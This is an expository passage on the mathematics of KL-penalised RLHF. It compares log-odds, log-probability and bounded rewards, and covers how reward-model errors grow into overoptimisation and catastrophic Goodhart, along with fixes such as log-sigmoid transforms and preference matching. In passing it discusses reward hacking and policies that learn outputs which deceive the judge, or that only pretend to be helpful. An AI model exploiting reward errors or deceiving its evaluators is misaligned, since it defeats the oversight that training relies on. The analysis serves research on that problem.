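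None of the five methods predicted the labels well when the preferences came from human crowdworkers. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences, which a method designed for one annotator cannot represent. An ensemble or Bayesian model can show that limited data leave the reward uncertain. But if all its members share a mistaken assumption about the annotators, they can all give similar but wrong log-odds.

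## What happens when a policy is optimised against the logit

Calibration tests use a fixed set of outputs. Once developers optimise a language model against a reward model, the scores determine which outputs become common, so small errors in the logit can have large effects.

### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt, and let $x$ be a possible response with reward $r(x)$. The KL-penalised objective is

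$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

To find the policy that maximises it, define

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta\ln(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta\ln Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_0$ cancels and leaves

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

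Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between training that fails because the target $\pi^*$ is wrong and training that fails because the model approximates the target poorly. Errors in the logit make the target wrong.

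### Log-probability and log-odds as rewards

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a judge calls $x$ good. If the reward is $\ln p(x)$ and $\beta = 1$, then $e^{r(x)} = p(x)$ and

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}\pi_0(x')\,p(x')}$$

By Bayes' rule, this distribution is exactly the reference policy conditioned on the judge labelling the output good. A developer could produce it without training by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every output the judge rejects.

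If the reward is instead a perfectly accurate logit, then $e^{r(x)} = p(x)/(1-p(x))$, so the policy weights each output by its odds. Take two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy, one with $p = 0.9$ and the other with $p = 0.999$. Conditioning makes the second $0.999/0.9 = 1.11$ times as likely as the first, whereas the logit makes it $999/9 = 111$ times as likely. The odds are the expected number of independent judges who would approve the output before the first one objected, but a developer who wants outputs that a judge would approve has no obvious reason to weight outputs by that number.

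The two weights differ by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which is close to 1 when $p$ is small. If no output has a probability of passing above 0.1, the factor is at most about 1.11. The logit is therefore a good substitute for the log-probability on hard problems where every output will probably fail, but a poor one when many outputs are nearly certain to pass.

Some developers reward the policy with a fresh yes-or-no verdict on each output. The expected reward is then $p(x)$, and the weight is $e^{p(x)/\beta}$. For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy, the table shows how many times more likely the better one becomes than the other under each reward.

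| Reward | 0.999 against 0.9, β = 1 | 0.999 against 0.9, β = 0.1 | 0.05 against 0.01, β = 1 | 0.05 against 0.01, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1.11 | 2.84 | 5.00 | 9.8 million |
| Log-odds | 111 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5.21 | 15 million |
| Probability | 1.10 | 2.69 | 1.04 | 1.49 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises each weight to the tenth power. If the reward is the log-probability, this is equivalent to conditioning on ten independent judges all approving the output.

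In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use Korbak and colleagues' result to suggest a way to train language models so that they produce a known conditional of the original distribution. Humans would estimate the probability that an output has some property, and the logarithm of that estimate would be the reward.

When a program checks the answer, $p$ is 0 or 1. Conditioning then removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. As $\beta$ falls, optimising a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones approaches the same result, because every right answer gets the same weight, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reward is a trained verifier's logit, the policy instead concentrates on whichever solution has the highest logit, even if thousands of others are equally correct.

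### Whether conditioning is the right aim

Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should produce a distribution of outputs, even if one output is the best. They concede that a user who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best output, but argue that the full distribution still helps measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

Other alignment researchers dispute the aim. Some argue that an optimal action is not random, so a well-trained policy should usually converge on the output that looks best, and a developer who wants ten different answers should include diversity in the reward. They still consider the KL penalty useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows it down enough for developers to update the reward model. Defenders of conditioning reply that human feedback may never be reliable enough to reward true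 statements on complex questions, and that staying near existing text gives some protection against bad feedback. They also distinguish a model meant to predict text, for which the original distribution has value in itself, from an agent meant to act.

Much of this dispute depends on how far the reward can be trusted. Unless the reward is exact, lowering $\beta$ can move the policy towards errors as well as towards better outputs.

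Even with an exact log-probability, the conditioned policy would also keep outputs that deceive the judge, because the label records what the judge approves. Hubinger and colleagues note that training on helpfulness could produce text from a very helpful AI or from an AI pretending to be helpful, because both would score well. They consider it plausible but uncertain that RLHF yields a conditional of the original model rather than some kind of agent.

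### How errors in the logit grow

If a logit is too high by $\delta$, the optimal policy multiplies that output's weight by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If an output's true probability is 0.99 and the model predicts 0.999, the logit is 2.31 too high. The output then gets about 10 times the correct weight at $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{10}$ times at $\beta = 0.1$. With log-probabilities as rewards, the same error multiplies the weight by only 1.01 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.09 at $\beta = 0.1$. Training penalises this error only slightly, since it raises the expected cross-entropy on that output by 0.014 nats.

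These factors can make a rare kind of overrated output dominate the optimised policy. Suppose that nearly all of the reference policy's outputs have a 0.99 probability of approval, which the model predicts correctly. One output in a million has a true probability of 0.5, but the model predicts 0.999. If the reward is the logit and $\beta = 0.1$, these overrated outputs make up more than 99.9% of the optimised policy's outputs, and the approval rate falls from 99% to 50%. If the reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability, the overrated outputs remain about one in a million.

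Optimising a policy against a score selects for outputs whose scores are too high, even when the errors average zero under the reference policy. Let the score be $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Suppose that under the reference policy $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, with variances $s^2$ and $\tau^2$, and that $X$ has mean zero. Weighting outputs by $e^{U/\beta}$ raises the mean of $V$ by $s^2/\beta$ and the mean of $X$ by $\tau^2/\beta$. Each output keeps the same score, but the scores of the optimised policy's outputs are now too high by $\tau^2/\beta$ on average.

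The divergence from the reference policy is $(s^2+\tau^2)/(2\beta^2)$, so the expected score rises in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Anthropic's researchers observed roughly this relationship during RLHF, and Korbak and colleagues say their Bayesian account does not yet explain it. Normally distributed scores would produce this relationship, at least for the optimal policies at different values of $\beta$.

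If a pointwise reward model is calibrated at every score for a given prompt, it is still calibrated for that prompt at the optimum. This is because the optimum reweights outputs by their scores alone, so outputs to the same prompt with the same score keep their relative probabilities.

That condition is much stronger than what a calibration test establishes. These tests pool many prompts and contain few examples of the scores that optimisation makes common. Suppose the reference policy's outputs had the same distribution of true and fitted log-odds as the inputs in Sur and Candès's simulation with five examples per feature. At $\beta = 1$, the optimised policy would have an average fitted logit of about 15.7 and average true log-odds of about 7.5. The reference policy would produce a logit above 15.7 only about once in 28,000 samples.

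Training also changes the policy through shared parameters, so it can make a whole style of response more common, even among responses with the same score. If past comparisons barely tested the effect of length, as in the earlier example on coverage, the reward per unit of length could be wrong by 1. At $\beta = 1$, a response five units longer would then get up to $e^5 \approx 148$ times the correct weight.

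### Overoptimisation and heavy-tailed errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on this problem. A separate reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied a "true" reward to compare with the proxy reward that the policy was optimised to raise. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the true reward eventually fell. Hubinger and colleagues highlight the paper's finding that an explicit KL penalty gave more proxy reward at the same divergence, but no more true reward. Stopping training at a chosen divergence worked about as well as the penalty.

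Independent normal errors can't explain a fall in true reward. In the calculation above, a share $\tau^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of the gain in score is error, but the true reward still rises as $\beta$ falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

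The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target score, however high, there is then a policy that reaches it on average while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. To construct one, raise the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, at a cost in KL divergence of about

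$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}$$

When $c = 10$ and the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, the divergence from the reference policy is about 0.16 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If that probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence stays near 10 nats however large $t$ is. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. If the true reward is light-tailed, the small divergence means its average can barely rise. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

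Two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B, have been tested for heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, its scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution but were still consistent with a light-tailed one. The tests also included a search for token strings with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so it would be a very inefficient way to gain reward.

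These measurements suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely for the two models, but they are measurements of scores rather than errors, and the search examined only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues point out that the extreme policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that reinforcement learning might not find them.

If the tails are light, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the error probably depends on the true reward. In one of their examples, $V$ is standard normal and the error is random only when $V$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range, so selecting ever higher scores stops improving the true reward. (They say the average true reward tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the selected outputs concentrate near the top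 of the range, but the gain is bounded either way.) The true reward falls only if the outputs with the largest errors are also worse than average, as when a reward model overrates padding that users dislike.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compared proxy and true reward in more recent experiments, and found that accuracy alone does not determine how well training works. A language model learns from the differences between the rewards of outputs it is likely to produce. In the simplest policy, where each output $x$ has its own adjustable logit, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that logit is

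$$\pi(x)\,\bigl(r(x) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\bigr)$$

If every likely output has nearly the same reward, all these slopes are close to zero, even if the reward model ranks the outputs perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

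To test this, they put several rewards on a common scale and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and responses from an existing dataset. Another reward kept the true ranking but reduced the differences between outputs.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset responses |
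|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, only the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, only dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

In 2025 experiments with a newer training method, a reward that kept the true reward's ranking but shrank the differences raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, so overoptimisation occurred with this method too.

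After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and $-0.51$ for accuracy on dataset responses. These correlations cover only six rewards, the five proxies and the deliberately flattened one, so they are weak evidence about reward models in general. In a test with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise accordingly. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model.

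Using the log-probability as the reward instead of the logit reduces the gap between outputs to which the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 from 2.31 to 0.009. This limits how much the policy can gain from the classifier's errors near certainty, but it also removes most of the signal for telling good outputs apart.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, build a reward from the conditioning argument. For a pointwise reward model with logit $f(x)$, the right choice is $\ln\sigma(f(x))$, the logarithm of the predicted probability. A comparison-trained reward has no fixed zero, so they first choose a reference response for each prompt and call an output good if a judge would prefer it to that response. The transformed reward is

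$$u(x) = \ln\sigma\bigl(r(x) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr)$$

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the rewards are accurate, optimising $u$ with $\beta = 1$ gives the reference policy conditioned on beating the reference response. Far below $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the transformed reward rises almost one for one with the original reward. Above $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, further increases in the original reward soon add almost nothing to the transformed reward.

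The transformation also gives a principled way to combine rewards. Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of being good enough on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their summed log-odds are equal, so adding the original rewards favours neither. If the two judgements are independent given the response, the chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.45. Adding the transformed rewards therefore favours the first response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to pass both.

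Wang and colleagues tested this with a small PaLM 2 language model and reward models with 220 million parameters. They used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards among the starting model's responses to each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence, both when a larger reward model was used to judge the responses and when a prompted language model was used. It also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which the original rewards encouraged.

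The log-sigmoid needs the reference response. Subtracting the reference's reward without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference's reward gave worse results than the original reward, because the zero point of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. If the reference is set too low, the reward flattens before the policy has improved much, which produces the slow training that Razin and colleagues describe.

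The evidence is also limited because the larger reward model used as an evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their errors. The prompted language model is a more independent check, but it is not a human judge.

### How much a bounded reward protects

With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under a log-probability reward can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of one over the average predicted probability, while a logit reward has no such limit. If the model predicts that a judge would approve 20% of the reference policy's outputs on average, no output can become more than five times as common under the log-probability reward, however badly the model overrates it.

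Lowering $\beta$ weakens this protection quickly. If the model predicts 0.2 for nearly every output but wrongly predicts almost 1 for a rare one, the error makes that output about five times as common at $\beta = 1$, but multiplies its weight relative to the others by almost ten million at $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probability also has no lower limit, so it does little to limit errors among bad outputs. If the model predicts 0.01 for an output with a true probability of 0.001, the output gets about ten times too much weight at $\beta = 1$ with either reward.

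Hubinger and colleagues suggest using a bounded reward when developers cannot obtain a probability. If all rewards lie within an interval of width $w$, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{w/\beta}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Bounding the reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart as Kwa and colleagues define it, but they warn that a bound can introduce a new error into the reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. The bound must also apply to each output's reward. If a developer instead applies a bounded function to the average reward, a heavy-tailed policy can still push that average close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the reference policy.

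### Matching preferences instead of conditioning

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, instead want the policy to produce responses in the proportions that the reward model's preferences imply, $e^{r(x)}/\sum_{x'} e^{r(x')}$. This is the preference distribution that Dumoulin and colleagues attribute to an annotator. Ordinary RLHF multiplies it by the reference policy, even when the reward model is perfect and $\beta = 1$.

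Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee nine times as often as tea, while people choose tea over coffee 70% of the time. The optimal policy weights coffee by $0.9 \times 0.3$ and tea by $0.1 \times 0.7$, so it still suggests coffee 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias. They call its extreme form, in which a minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as a prior, which should influence the result.

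To remove that influence, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the policy's entropy and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[r(x) - \ln\pi(x)\bigr]$$

The derivation at the start of this section then applies with $\beta = 1$ and no $\pi_0$, so the optimum is exactly the preference distribution. The paper also proves that this result requires the term $-\ln\pi(x)$, apart from added terms that do not change the optimum.

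Applied directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, the method produced unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Lower perplexity generally means more natural text. OPT's vocabulary allows about $10^{235}$ strings of 50 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Without the reference policy, only the reward can keep gibberish rare in the policy's output, and to do so it would have to be hundreds of units lower for gibberish than for sensible responses.

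Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the divergence between the policy's implied preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. On Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, their method reduced this divergence to 1.57, from 2.23 with ordinary RLHF. Their best reported improvement on OPT-1.3B was from 1.16 to 0.68.

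The remaining divergence is large, and the metric compares the policy with the reward model rather than with people, so any error in the reward model becomes part of the target. On Llama-2-7B, the average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and hardly any whole response is that probable. The experiments therefore presumably applied the thresholds to single tokens, although the supporting theorem concerns whole responses.

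Matching preferences is also suitable only for prompts with no single correct answer. If 90% of judges prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, a policy that matches them exactly gives the wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it gives either. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for matching only on questions of opinion or taste.
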